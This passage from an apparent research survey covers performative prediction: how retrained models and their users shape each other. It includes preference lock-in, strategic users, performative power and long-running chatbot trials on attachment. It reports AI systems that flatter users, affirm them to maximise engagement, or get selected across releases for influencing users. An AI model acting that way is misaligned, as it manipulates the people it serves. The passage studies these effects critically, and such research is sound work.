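When a company replaces a flattering assistant with last year's blunter one, some users have come to expect praise and may rate the old model lower than they did the first time. The theory of stable and optimal points rules this out, because its distribution map D(θ) always gives the same data distribution for the same model.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, let the next data depend on the users' current state as well as on the model. They replace the distribution map with a *transition map*,

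dₜ = Tr(dₜ₋₁; θₜ),

where dₜ₋₁ is the distribution of data before the release of model θₜ and dₜ is the distribution after it. The distribution doubles as a record of the state that users are in. Three definitions follow:

- A distribution d is a *fixed point* of a model θ if Tr(d; θ) = d, so the data stop changing while θ stays in service.
- A *stable pair* is a model and a distribution such that the distribution is a fixed point of the model and the model is the best fit to the distribution. This is the joint resting point of model and users.
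- The *long-run loss* of a model is its loss on its own fixed point, and the optimal model is the one with the lowest long-run loss.

These definitions require that users eventually settle. Brown and colleagues guarantee this by assuming a sensitivity ε below 1, meaning that a change in the old data or in the model changes the new data by at most ε times as much. Each model then has exactly one fixed point, and users reach it from any starting state if the model stays in service long enough.

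### Resting points and long-term plans

The biased coin example from the basic theory can be extended so that the bias depends on past models as well as the current one. Let s be the amount by which the current chance of heads for coins marked +1 exceeds 50 per cent. In the original version, releasing model θ immediately sets s to 0.2 + 0.25θ. Suppose instead that s moves only a tenth of the way to that value in each round. This is an example of what Brown and colleagues call a geometric decay response, in which the influence of each past model fades by a constant factor.

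Retraining sets θ equal to the current s, so the coin still settles at θ = 0.267, but more slowly. Each round now removes 7.5 per cent of the remaining distance instead of 75 per cent, so halving the distance takes about nine rounds.

A planner who chose every version with later versions in mind would settle elsewhere. Say the planner minimises the total loss and counts each version's loss g times as much as the loss of the version before it. Working out the best steady policy gives

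θ = 0.2 / (0.75 − 0.25κ), with κ = 0.1 / (1 − 0.9g),

where κ is the share of a forecast's lasting effect that the planner takes into account.

| Who chooses the model | θ | Forecast for X = +1 | True chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain retraining (κ = 0) | 0.267 | 76.7% | 76.7% |
| Planner who counts only the current version (g = 0) | 0.276 | 77.6% | 76.9% |
| Planner with g = 0.9 | 0.323 | 82.3% | 78.1% |
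| Planner who weighs all versions almost equally (g near 1) | 0.4 | 90% | 80% |

The forecasts become more exaggerated as the planner looks further ahead. If users change slowly, the incentive to influence them is weak for a process that looks only one release ahead and strong for one that adds up results over many releases. In the unit tests' terms, the planner is an outer loop with a long interval.

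The last row is also the optimal model as Brown and colleagues define it. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that this definition covers only plans that keep one model in service forever, whereas a planner of the kind used in reinforcement learning could release a different model each round. Such a planner can't do worse, since it could still choose to keep the same model, and it might do better by using one version to change people and another to benefit from the change.

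Memory can widen the gap between stable and optimal models. Brown and colleagues prove that every stable model lies within 2Lε/(γ(1 − ε)) of every optimal one, where L measures how strongly the loss responds to the data and γ is the curvature of the loss. Without memory, the bound is 2Lε/γ. The extra factor of 1/(1 − ε) appears because a model that stays deployed can keep adding to its earlier effects. At ε = 0.9, this factor makes the bound ten times as large.

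### Memory that delays and memory that accumulates

In the coin example, memory only postponed the users' response. Memory can also add to the response, and then a loop that used to settle may run away. Brown and colleagues give an example with squared error in which the new outcome is

1 + ε × (the last outcome) + ε × θ.

Retraining sets θ to the last outcome, so each round replaces θ with 1 + 2εθ. Without the memory term, the update is 1 + εθ, as in the earlier example, and θ settles whenever ε is below 1. With memory, ε must be below ½. For ε = 0.4, memory moves the resting point from 1.67 to 5. For ε = 0.6, θ settles at 2.5 without memory, but with memory it goes from 1 to 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37 and keeps growing. In general, their guarantee of convergence requires ε(1 + β/γ), instead of εβ/γ, to be below 1, where β is the smoothness of the loss.

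Waiting until users have settled before retraining, which Brown and colleagues call delayed repeated risk minimization, doesn't help here. With ε = 0.6, a model θ that stays in service eventually produces an outcome of 2.5 + 1.5θ, so if a company waits each time, its model goes from 1 to 4, 8.5 and 15.25. Waiting makes every correction larger because it lets each version have its full effect.

Users who respond slowly can even stabilise the loop if the feedback is self-defeating. Suppose that raising a traffic forecast by one point eventually lowers traffic by three. If drivers respond fully between retrainings, each error becomes three times as large and changes sign, so the forecasts swing more and more widely. If drivers make only a fifth of their remaining adjustment between retrainings, the error shrinks to 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 of its size each round, and the loop settles quickly. The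 swings would return if the company waited for drivers to adjust fully before retraining. Slow responses don't stabilise a loop with self-reinforcing feedback. If each one-point change in the model eventually moved the outcome by 1.2 points in the same direction, errors would grow however slowly users responded, though slower responses would make them grow more slowly.

People also differ in how quickly they react. Brown and colleagues took the credit-scoring simulation from the memoryless theory and made three copies of its borrowers. The first group adjusted its features to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. One lender retrained every round, and another retrained every third round, once all groups had caught up. At the two weaker levels of feedback, the lender that waited needed fewer retrainings, but retraining every round always took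 less time. Over the first ten rounds, the fastest group received 2.37 per cent more favourable predictions than the slowest when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09 per cent more when it waited.

At those two levels, accuracy was high long before the model stopped changing. A company that tracked only its main performance metric could therefore conclude that the feedback loop had stabilised while users and the model were still adjusting to each other.

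Brown and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check in practice whether a fixed transition map exists, so they suggest reading their theorems as conditional statements about worlds that don't react too strongly. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* drops the assumption of a fixed map and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of releases, but its notion of stability is weaker. A sequence of models is stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. Users may keep changing throughout a stable sequence.

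### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues apply the same idea to a generator of text or images whose users gradually come to like what it produces. Each round has three steps:

1. The model produces K candidates, and a user picks one. A candidate x earns a reward r(x) between −1 and 1, depending on how well its features match the user's current taste, and the user picks it with a probability proportional to e raised to τr(x). A higher τ means pickier users.
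2. The next model trains on a mixture. A share η consists of outputs that users picked, and the rest is reference data, such as real photographs.
3. Users' taste moves a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's outputs.

When K is large, the model's probability p of producing x and the users' taste w follow

pₜ₊₁(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × pₜ(x) × e^(τrₜ(x)) / Zₜ

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − β)wₜ + β × (average features under pₜ₊₁),

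where p_ref is the reference data and Zₜ is the average of e^(τrₜ) over the model's current outputs.

With no reference data (η = 1), any single output can become a resting point, where the model produces only that output and users' taste matches it exactly. Wei and colleagues call the approach to such a point "winner lock-in" and prove that it happens once an output has a very large lead. For outputs whose features have nothing in common, their proof requires that the model already produces the eventual winner more than 87.5 per cent of the time and that users' taste is already close to it.

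A smaller lead can be enough, and the speed of user change then decides who wins. Take two kinds of answer, A and B, with nothing in common. The model starts by giving A 80 per cent of the time, but users prefer B, with a reward of 0.75 against 0.25 for A. With τ = 1, they would pick B over A in 62 per cent of direct comparisons. Running the two equations gives these shares of A:

| Round | Slow users (β = 0.1) | Fast users (β = 0.5) |
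|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 71% | 71% |
| 2 | 62% | 70% |
| 3 | 53% | 74% |
| 5 | 39% | 86% |
| 10 | 12% | 99.7% |

Slow users keep their preference for B long enough for their choices to retrain the model. Fast users get used to A before their choices can correct the model, and from the third round on they ask for more A. In both cases the model eventually gives users exactly what they have come to want, so the final ratings are equally high. A company looking only at those ratings could not tell that the fast users had adapted to an accident of the first model.

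This loop doesn't reward the model for changing users' preferences. Users pick outputs by the preferences they already have, so an output that shifts those preferences is no more likely to be picked than an equally welcome one that doesn't. Each round has only one model, so no comparison between versions can favour influence either. The fast users lose their original preferences because the loop settles at a self-consistent point, and this would happen even if the company had removed every incentive to influence them.

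Much depends on the assumption that tastes can drift without limit. Real people may have some preferences that no assistant changes. Suppose users move each round towards a blend of the model's outputs and their own original taste. If the original taste makes up more than two thirds of the blend, B wins in the example however fast users adapt, because even users who saw only A would prefer B. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* supports this more hopeful view with its earlier result, in a different setting, that retraining can find the part of a signal that doesn't depend on the model.

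### How much outside data it takes

Reference data can also prevent lock-in. Wei and colleagues prove that there is a single resting point, which the loop reaches from any start, if

η(Lₚ + 2L_w) < 1, with Lₚ = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

Lₚ limits how much a change in the model can grow in one retraining, and L_w limits how strongly a change in users' tastes affects the next model. The second term is needed because tastes are allowed to change.

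The condition allows at most a sixth of the data to come from the model, even if users pick almost at random, and only about 0.3 per cent for τ = 1. The two-answer example suggests that this is much stricter than necessary. If the reference data contain A and B equally often, the equations have a single, balanced resting point as long as the model's share of the data is at most 2/(2 + τ), which is two thirds for τ = 1. Above that limit, whichever answer gets ahead stays ahead. With 90 per cent of the data from the model, for example, the leading answer settles at about 91 per cent of outputs. The limit doesn't depend on β, the speed at which users change, but it exists only because they change. If they remained indifferent between A and B, any amount of reference data would restore the balance.

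Wei and colleagues tested their results on an image generator trained on ten classes of pictures, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each of 20 rounds, the model produced 10,000 images, a formula simulating users' choices picked 5,000 of them, and the model trained further on those, mixed in some runs with real pictures. Without real pictures, airplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the images to more than 95 per cent when the simulated users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when they initially preferred cats. When real pictures made up nine tenths of the training data, the classes stayed close to equal with either initial preference.

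The experiments show that a model can lock in after starting with no lead, and that reference data works even when the share of model-made images is far above the proved limit. At the τ of 5 used in these runs, the theorem allows less than one model-made image in ten billion, but the model's share was one in ten. The experiments are a weak test of changing tastes, because the simulated users moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model in each round and so could cover at most 18 per cent of the distance over 20 rounds. The users also began with a pure taste for airplanes, the class that eventually won, so a model would have locked in on airplanes in much the same way if that taste had never moved. Wei and colleagues report that varying the users' speed mainly changed how fast tastes drifted. A harder test would start the model and its users with different favourites, as in the two-answer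 example.

The choice of reference data matters as well as the amount. In one experiment, the target was for four of the classes to keep at least 8 per cent of the images each, and those classes were assigned a higher collection cost. When half the data were real, with equal numbers from every class, the four made up only 5.9 to 7.7 per cent each. A mixture weighted towards these four kept them all above 8 per cent with only a third real data, at about two thirds of the cost of the equal mixture that met the target.

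### Getting stuck with a shared goal

The fast users in the example at least ended up with what they had come to want. Banihashem and colleagues show that retraining can leave users with results they don't want, even when users and the system have the same goal. Their model combines three features of chat assistants: users adapt strategically to the model, a prompt reveals only part of what they want, and the company retrains greedily, never trying an option just to learn about it.

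They find two ways this can fail. First, the system can settle at a poorer outcome because it explored too little. This has a positive, though possibly small, probability in every instance of their model. Second, in a substantial set of instances, not just rare coincidences, the system ends up strictly worse than it began.

An invented example, separate from their model, shows how both can come about. A drafting assistant serves people who want either a casual note (60 per cent) or a formal letter (40 per cent). A draft in the right style is worth 100 points to the user and to the company, and one in the wrong style is worth nothing. The model sees only the prompt. Someone who wants a formal letter can add a style keyword, which costs 5 points of effort. Two conventions can then persist:

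- *The keyword works.* People who want formal letters use it, and the model obeys it. The average is 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 95 = 98 points.
- *The keyword is dead.* Nobody uses it, and the model writes casual notes for everyone. The average is 60 points.

In the second convention, a user who tried the keyword would waste the effort, and a model that learned to obey it would gain nothing while nobody typed it. Neither side gains by changing alone, even though their interests don't conflict. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) proves that in games with fully shared payoffs, the gap between such an equilibrium and the best outcome can be arbitrarily large.

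Now suppose the keyword works at launch, and the company retrains on users' reactions, each of which points to the right style 80 per cent of the time. With three reactions to prompts containing the keyword, there is a 10.4 per cent chance that most of them point to the wrong style. If that happens, the model starts writing casual notes in response to the keyword, people stop using the keyword, and the average falls from 98 points to 60. With eleven reactions the risk drops to 1.2 per cent, but it never reaches zero, however many reactions there are. If the model hadn't known the keyword at launch, the same misleading reactions would have kept the average at 60.

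An unlucky batch of data does little lasting harm when the next batch can correct it. But here, users sensibly respond to the error by no longer sending the prompts that would have revealed it. If the company and users took turns changing, and each judged the other's behaviour correctly, their shared score could never fall, because each would change only to raise it. The score can fall only if the data is misleading, or if both sides change at once and each adapts to what the other has just stopped doing.

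How often users experiment therefore matters a lot. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) suggests that people may try several prompts in one sitting but, over longer periods, mostly repeat what has worked. In the example, a few people who retried the keyword every month would give the company fresh evidence if the model sometimes answered them formally, or if they complained when it didn't. Users do revise their habits when the model changes. Lin (2025) found that users of the image generator Midjourney chose different words after an upgrade.

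Greedy learning, which never explores, can succeed in the long run, and Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out exactly when it does in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*. Roughly, it succeeds if learning how well a poor option performs is enough to reveal that it is poor. Almost any sensible method would also succeed in those problems. The drafting assistant doesn't meet this condition, because the company can't tell from an average of 60 points that 98 was available.

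A model's output can also narrow while users' tastes stay the same, because users don't fully tell it what they want. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) models users who decide how much effort to spend on explaining their preferences to an AI. Those with common tastes accept the default output, while those with unusual tastes explain more. When later versions train on the results, the default outputs gather at a single point, and a few other clusters form among users who explained more. The next version then pulls each user's output towards the nearest cluster. The clusters preserve some variety, but the training data increasingly reflect what users settled for rather than what they wanted.

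### Who adapts to whom

The two-answer example suggested that the slower side gets the outcome it prefers. Research on *strategic classification*, in which people adjust their features to get a better decision, has found something similar. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (2021) distinguishes *proactive* decision-makers from *reactive* ones. A proactive decision-maker changes its rule so rarely that people adapt fully before the next change, so it can choose each rule with their response in mind. Over time it reaches the outcome that is best for a decision-maker who moves first. A reactive one updates faster than people adapt, so it keeps fitting its rule to their current behaviour, and the process ends at the outcome that is best for people who move first. In some simple problems, both sides do better when the people move first.

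A company that retrains every few hours is reactive in this sense, but its users can lead only if they choose their behaviour with its effect on later versions in mind. Most people use an assistant to get something done today. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, asks how far ahead a user would have to look to lead. In this model, a deliberate part of the user decides whether to engage with an item, an impulsive part decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises engagement.

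One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot that can either affirm everything a person says or help them make progress. If affirming conversations run for 20 messages and helpful ones for 10, the chatbot will affirm unless the person refuses affirmation more than half the time. Each time they refuse, they give up some comfort now for better conversations later. Shirali proves that people can steer the algorithm toward their own interests if they look further ahead than a critical horizon. Otherwise, the algorithm steers them toward its objective. The horizon can be long, and other users can lengthen it because their preferences also affect the algorithm's default. A signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click that means "not this", shortens it considerably.

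The users' short-sightedness causes the harm here, and making the model's training more short-sighted would not fix it. Users who do plan ahead create a different problem for the company. According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023), their choices depend on the algorithm they are trying to steer, so a platform can't safely reuse data from those choices to train a different one. A person who skips every affirming reply so that the chatbot will give fewer of them may still enjoy one now and then, but the next version will learn that they never want any.

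## Measuring how far a deployed model moves its users

A release cycle can select for influence only if versions differ enough in how they change users. In the earlier calculation, version B's influence added kaΔz to its lead, where k and a are the timing and attribution factors and Δz is the difference in influence. Since k and a can only shrink Δz, selection for influence will be weak if no version moves users very far.

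### Performative power

Hardt and colleagues define the performative power that limits a firm's gain from steering as

P = max over actions f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))],

where z(u) is a user's data as things stand, z_f(u) is the data the same user would produce if the firm took action f, and dist is a measure of distance. An investigator has to choose the people, the data and the actions. On a video platform, these could be viewers, the hours they spend on radical videos, and the rankings the platform could use. For a chat assistant, the data could be how generously users would rate a fixed set of answers, and the actions could be the versions the company might release. The average effects of two candidates could then differ by at most 2P, since neither can move users further than P from where they are now.

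P measures change in any direction. If a version made half its users ten points more generous and the other half ten points less, P would be at least ten points, even though average approval would stay the same.

Nobody can try every action, but the effect of any single action is a lower bound on P. An investigator can measure that effect without knowing what the firm is trying to achieve or how its algorithm works.

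An upper bound on a service's power to move its users requires assumptions about them. Hardt and colleagues derive one for people who change their behaviour, at some effort or expense, in return for a favourable decision. Nobody would accept a burden greater than the service's advantage over the best alternative, so a service with no such advantage has no power. Competition can also reduce power, while personalisation increases it, because a firm that treats each person differently can push everyone to their own limit. The bound may not hold for changes in taste, because it assumes that people weigh the burden of changing, and someone who gradually comes to enjoy flattery may never notice one.

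### Rearranging search results

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured a lower bound on performative power in web search. Their browser extension, Powermeter, randomly left each results page unchanged, swapped two results, or hid advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months it recorded 56,971 clicks by 85 people, nearly all on Google. Moving the top result down one place cut its share of clicks from 43 to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places cut its share by 27 percentage points, so Google's performative power for this outcome is at least 0.27. The researchers recruited participants personally, so the exact figures may not apply to everyone, but the European Commission found a similar effect for a two-place drop in its antitrust case against Google.

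In every arrangement, the result in first place got the most clicks. An algorithm that ranked results by clicks would therefore tend to keep whichever of these orders it started with, so all of them are close to performatively stable. Google's order seemed the most relevant, since its top result drew more clicks in first place than the other results did when placed first.

These figures measure power over what people do now, and the design deliberately leaves out lasting change. A person who clicks on a worse link because it comes first hasn't come to prefer worse links. Each search got its own random arrangement, which is valid only if one arrangement doesn't affect later searches, so Mendler-Dünner and colleagues kept their changes small.

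The same kind of tool can measure changes in attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an extension that reordered posts on X to show people more or less partisan hostility and surveyed them within the feed. It reports that the reordering changed how people felt about the other political side.

### Month-long trials with chatbots

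For chat assistants, the most direct evidence comes from trials in which people use a model for weeks. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much a Llama model acted like a friend to its users. They did this by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations, at a strength between −1 (cold and formal) and +1 (very warm). Each of 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The model's weights stayed fixed, so retraining can't explain any change over the month.

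In the first conversation, users rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, because people had tired of the warmer versions and come to like the colder ones more. But users also seemed to grow more attached. Their sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 1.9 points a week, and slightly faster with the warmer versions, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose access. After the month, users of the warmer versions were 5.8 points more interested in seeking AI companionship in future. In a separate group of 1,506 people who had only one conversation, warmth made no detectable difference a month later.

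The result of a long A/B test of these versions would therefore depend on what the company measured. The warmer versions' advantage in ratings shrinks over time, but their advantage in return visits could grow as users become more attached. The trial couldn't measure return visits because it scheduled the conversations. Attachment and the desire for future companionship were highest at a strength of 0.5, below the maximum. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the median model released in 2025 was at about 0.28, so somewhat warmer versions might have had more influence.

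They also found that 23 per cent of individuals came to want the AI more while liking it less. This figure alone is weak evidence of dependence, since random variation in both trends would put about a quarter of people in that group. The comparison between versions is more informative. The odds of this pattern were 1.28 times as high with the warmer versions as with the colder ones.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a 28-day trial run with OpenAI. They randomly assigned people to talk to ChatGPT every day about personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Before and after the trial, 981 participants answered separate questions about whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI and with a human.

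| Assigned topic | Would choose AI, before | Would choose AI, after | Would choose a human, before | Would choose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |
| All | 25.4% | 31.9% | 82.1% | 76.5% |

Every participant used ChatGPT and answered the same survey twice, so neither using ChatGPT nor repeating the survey can explain why preferences shifted only in some groups. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues found that emotional conversations raised the desire for AI companionship by 7.5 points more than political ones did.

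The groups in the ChatGPT trial already differed at the start, by more than random assignment would usually produce. Dropouts and exclusions among the 2,539 people who enrolled may explain this. The analysis adjusts for initial preferences, but it can't correct for everything that made people drop out. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, and nobody checked whom they later turned to. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses some of these problems by comparing 21 days of chatbot use with 21 days of word games, then asking people four weeks later whether they had continued. *Longitudinal Study on Social and Emotional Use of AI Conversational Agent* (2025) relies more on memory, since it asked people after five weeks how their comfort with AI support had changed.

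A growing preference for AI affects the release cycle only if it changes the feedback. In two further experiments, Shi and colleagues asked people whether they would rather share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then assigned them a partner at random. After talking for five minutes, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a human. Among those who talked to an AI, people who had wanted one rated the conversation higher than people who had wanted a human, although another language model graded the AI's replies as equally empathetic in both groups.

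Similar answers can therefore earn better ratings from people who already prefer AI. If using an assistant creates that preference, and the preference makes people rate more generously, each version would raise the ratings of the next. The experiments support the claim that use creates the preference, but not that the preference raises ratings, because the researchers couldn't randomise who preferred AI to begin with.

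The ChatGPT trial also compared topics instead of model versions, so it is evidence that users change (z), but not that some versions change them more than others (Δz). It does suggest that versions might differ in this effect if some validate users' feelings more often. People who received more of this validation from ChatGPT were more likely to prefer AI at the end, even after adjusting for topic and initial preference. However, people who were growing closer to the assistant may have shared more feelings, and so received more validation.

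### The lock-in hypothesis

These trials follow users through a single version of a model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that, over many versions, models learn beliefs from users, repeat them with added authority, and learn them again, until the population settles on a false belief that new evidence can hardly shift.

In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI try to estimate an unknown number. People make noisy measurements and combine them with the AI's belief, while the AI combines everyone's beliefs. Each belief has a precision, which measures how confidently it is held. The AI multiplies the precision of people's beliefs by a trust factor λ₁, and people multiply the precision of the AI's belief by λ₂. People mistakenly treat the AI's belief as independent evidence, although it already incorporates their own beliefs.

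Suppose there are 100 people, both trust factors are 0.1, and everyone starts with one unit of confidence. The AI collects 100 × 0.1 = 10 units, and each person gets 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit back. The echo is as strong as the original, which is the threshold. In general, the group settles on a false value if

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1,

and otherwise reaches the truth. Above the threshold, the echoes of early measurements grow exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so the early ones drown out the rest.

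"False" here means not exactly equal to the true number. The theorem puts no lower limit on the error, and a large group with good early measurements could lock in a value close to the truth. Trust may also fall as the group grows, which would make the threshold harder to reach. The model describes settling at a self-consistent point, not selection for influence.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. GPT-4.1 Nano played 100 people with opinions on a question from a Reddit debate forum, as well as an "authority" that read all their opinions and broadcast a summary. Over 200 rounds, opinions converged near one end of the scale on each of the four questions tested. This is weak evidence about real people, because the simulated ones had instructions on how much to trust the authority, received no new facts, and shared the tendencies of a single language model.

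For evidence from real users, they turned to WildChat, a record of 837,989 conversations with GPT models on a separate website over about a year. They extracted concepts from users' messages, arranged them in a tree of nested clusters, and scored diversity as

D = 1 − log E[|T| / |T_uv|] / log |T|,

where |T| is the number of concepts in the whole tree, and |T_uv| is the number in the smallest cluster containing two randomly drawn concepts, u and v. Unrelated concepts give a score of 1 and identical ones a score of 0. The main analysis used only concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

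Diversity fell over time among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5 Turbo, so there was no consistent long-run trend. The stronger evidence comes from the dates when the website switched to a new model version. Qiu and colleagues used a *regression kink design*, which looks for a sudden change in slope at a known date. Most other influences, such as a gradual change in who visits the site, should have smooth effects, so a kink on the day of a switch suggests that the switch caused it. The main measure showed a significant downward kink at all three switches with available data, but only two of the six measures showed one at the last GPT-3.5 update.

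Different people might also have been using the site after each switch. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for each user's identity, language and other factors. All six measures of diversity fell after updates, but only two falls were statistically significant, and the fall in the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

Even a real kink would show only that something about the switch changed what people wrote. The cause could be the new version's style or abilities, regardless of the data it was trained on. To attribute the change to the feedback loop, researchers would have to compare updates trained on recent user data with updates that weren't, and three switches are too few for that. Messages may also have narrowed because people learned which requests work well, without their beliefs narrowing. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't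 certain why diversity fell. They suggest that AI companies run randomised trials, or that outside researchers alter chatbot answers with a browser extension, as Powermeter did for search results.

### Preferences that change without a model

People's answers also change when no model is influencing them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose, without advice from an AI, which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Participants saw eight facts about each patient, such as years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Each session had 60 choices, and six of them appeared twice in every session. The main analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks.

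When a question was repeated, people on average gave something other than their usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Keswani and colleagues also fitted a simple model to each person's answers in each session. Agreement between a person's models tended to be lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

This instability makes preferences harder to learn. Models trained on one person's choices made errors 16 percentage points more often for people who were unstable in both respects than for people who were stable in both. In three of four tests, errors for the unstable group also increased with time after training. This could be one reason reward models go out of date, as Meta's did.

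Random changes of mind largely cancel out in a group average, so they are unlikely to explain the shift among ChatGPT users. They are a bigger problem for claims about individuals. But some of the changes in the kidney study were in the same direction. About half of the participants answered repeated questions consistently, and they tended to rely on fewer facts in later sessions. They may have been tired or may have worked out what mattered to them, but their choices alone are not enough to tell which. If an assistant's users changed together in this way, researchers who compared them before and after without a control group would attribute the change to the model.

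### Separating the model's effect from ordinary drift

Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, call changes in the data that a model causes *performative drift* and all other changes *intrinsic drift*. Standard drift detectors can't tell them apart. Their own method, CheckerBoard, replaces some of the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern and checks whether the data follow it. Suppose a lender wants to know whether approving certain applicants attracts more people like them. The method would work roughly like this:

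1. The lender divides applicants into income bands, approves everyone in alternate bands and rejects everyone else. After a fixed number of applications, called a trial, it swaps the approved and rejected bands.
2. It compares the mix of applicants at the start and end of each trial.
3. It tests whether the approved kinds of applicant became more common relative to the rejected kinds over many trials.

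A recession might also change who applies, but it wouldn't reverse direction every time the lender swapped the bands.

In simulations, the method reliably detected strong performative drift and could usually distinguish it from intrinsic drift. It needed longer trials to detect weak effects. When there was no performative drift, it raised false alarms in 0 to 20 per cent of runs, often far above the 1 per cent expected from its significance level. It also worked on two real data sets to which the researchers had added artificial feedback, but failed on credit-card records in which only 0.172 per cent of transactions belonged to the rarer class. Intrinsic drift can still cause errors if the data change faster than the trials, or if a group of cases moves from one band to another during a trial.

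The method is also less sensitive when the ordinary model still handles part of the traffic. If that model has already brought the population to a stable state, there is no drift to detect, even if the model influenced the population heavily before then.

CheckerBoard requires deliberately wrong predictions, which would be unacceptable for many loan or medical decisions. A chat company could avoid this by switching between two acceptable answer styles on different topics and checking whether users' requests and ratings follow the switches, but each style would have to stay in place long enough for users to adapt. If adaptation takes months, a single trial could span several model releases.

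## Several providers retraining on the same users

Many people use more than one AI assistant, and those who use only one can usually switch, so the feedback a provider collects depends partly on what its rivals release. Users may leave for a provider that serves them better, which changes who supplies the feedback. They may also keep using several providers, whose models then all help shape the same people.

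### Users who move to the provider that serves them best

Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, study what happens when users move between providers that keep retraining. They divide the population into groups, which can be demographic groups, single people or kinds of task. Each group's data stay the same throughout, so nobody's tastes change. Two steps repeat:

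1. Each group shifts some of its use towards the providers whose models have a lower average loss for that group. For instance, it might multiply its share of use at each provider by e^(−c × loss), where c sets how fast users move, and then rescale the shares so that they add up to one.
2. Each provider updates its model to lower the average loss of the users it has now.

Neither users nor providers plan ahead, but the steps they take both lower the *total risk*, which is the average loss of all users with whichever providers they use. A group that moves to a better provider lowers its own loss and leaves everyone else's unchanged. A provider that refits lowers the loss of its current users and affects nobody else, so the total risk never rises. The process closely resembles k-means clustering, a standard algorithm that alternately assigns each data point to the nearest centre and moves each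 centre to the middle of its points.

Dean and colleagues prove that stable states are almost always *segmented*, meaning that each group uses a single provider. If a group is split between two providers and one becomes slightly better for it, more of the group moves to that provider, which then fits the group more closely, and the rest follow. A group can stay split only if both providers already have the best possible model for it, and a small change in the losses can end that tie.

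A segmented state can still be poor. In a version of one of their examples, users want different levels of detail, and a user's loss is the squared distance between the level they want and the level the model provides. Forty-five per cent of users want level 0, another 45 per cent want level 1, and 10 per cent want level 5.

| Market | Models | Who uses them | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider | 0.95 | everyone | 2.05 |
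| Two providers, poor split | 0 and 1.73 | users who want 0; users who want 1 or 5 | 1.31 |
| Two providers, good split | 0.5 and 5 | users who want 0 or 1; users who want 5 | 0.225 |

Both splits are stable. In the poor one, users who want 1 are 0.73 away from their own provider and 1 away from the other, so they stay. The split the market reaches depends on where it starts, and the gap between the two splits can be arbitrarily large. Even so, both are better than a single provider. More generally, if a provider that did not serve all its users ideally divides into two identical ones, almost any small disturbance moves the market to a state with lower total risk. In a simulation that went from 2 providers to 50, the total risk fell, but some groups became worse off when a new provider joined.

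Dean and colleagues also simulated three providers that predict commuting times for six racial groups in California census data. Each group started out split almost equally among the providers and ended up entirely with one of them.

Total risk never rises in this process, but one provider's average loss can rise or fall. In the poor split, the provider at 1.73 has an average loss of 2.38. If its users who want 5 left, it could serve the rest perfectly and its average loss would fall to zero. Average approval in an A/B test likewise rises when dissatisfied users drop out, which is more likely when they can switch to a rival. Ranking versions by the number of satisfied users would avoid this problem.

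### Providers that serve only their own users well

A specialised provider can satisfy its own users with a model that would be useless to everyone else. Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026) examine this in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* by evaluating each provider on the whole population, including people who use its rivals. In their setup, each user goes to a habitual provider with probability τ and otherwise picks the provider with the lowest loss. The chosen provider then adjusts its model slightly to fit that user.

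This process converges, but it can converge to what they call the *overspecialization trap*. A provider that serves some people badly never sees them, so it can't learn to serve them better. They prove that if τ is at least ½, for any two positive numbers, however far apart, there is a market where some model has a whole-population loss below the smaller number, but one provider ends up with a loss above the larger.

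The proof uses two groups of users. Every user supplies a number x, where x² averages 1, and a model answers θx. For example, the right answer could be 9x for the 1 per cent of users who habitually use provider 1, and −x for everyone else, who habitually use provider 2.

| Model | θ | Loss for the 1% | Loss for the 99% | Whole-population loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider 1 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 99 |
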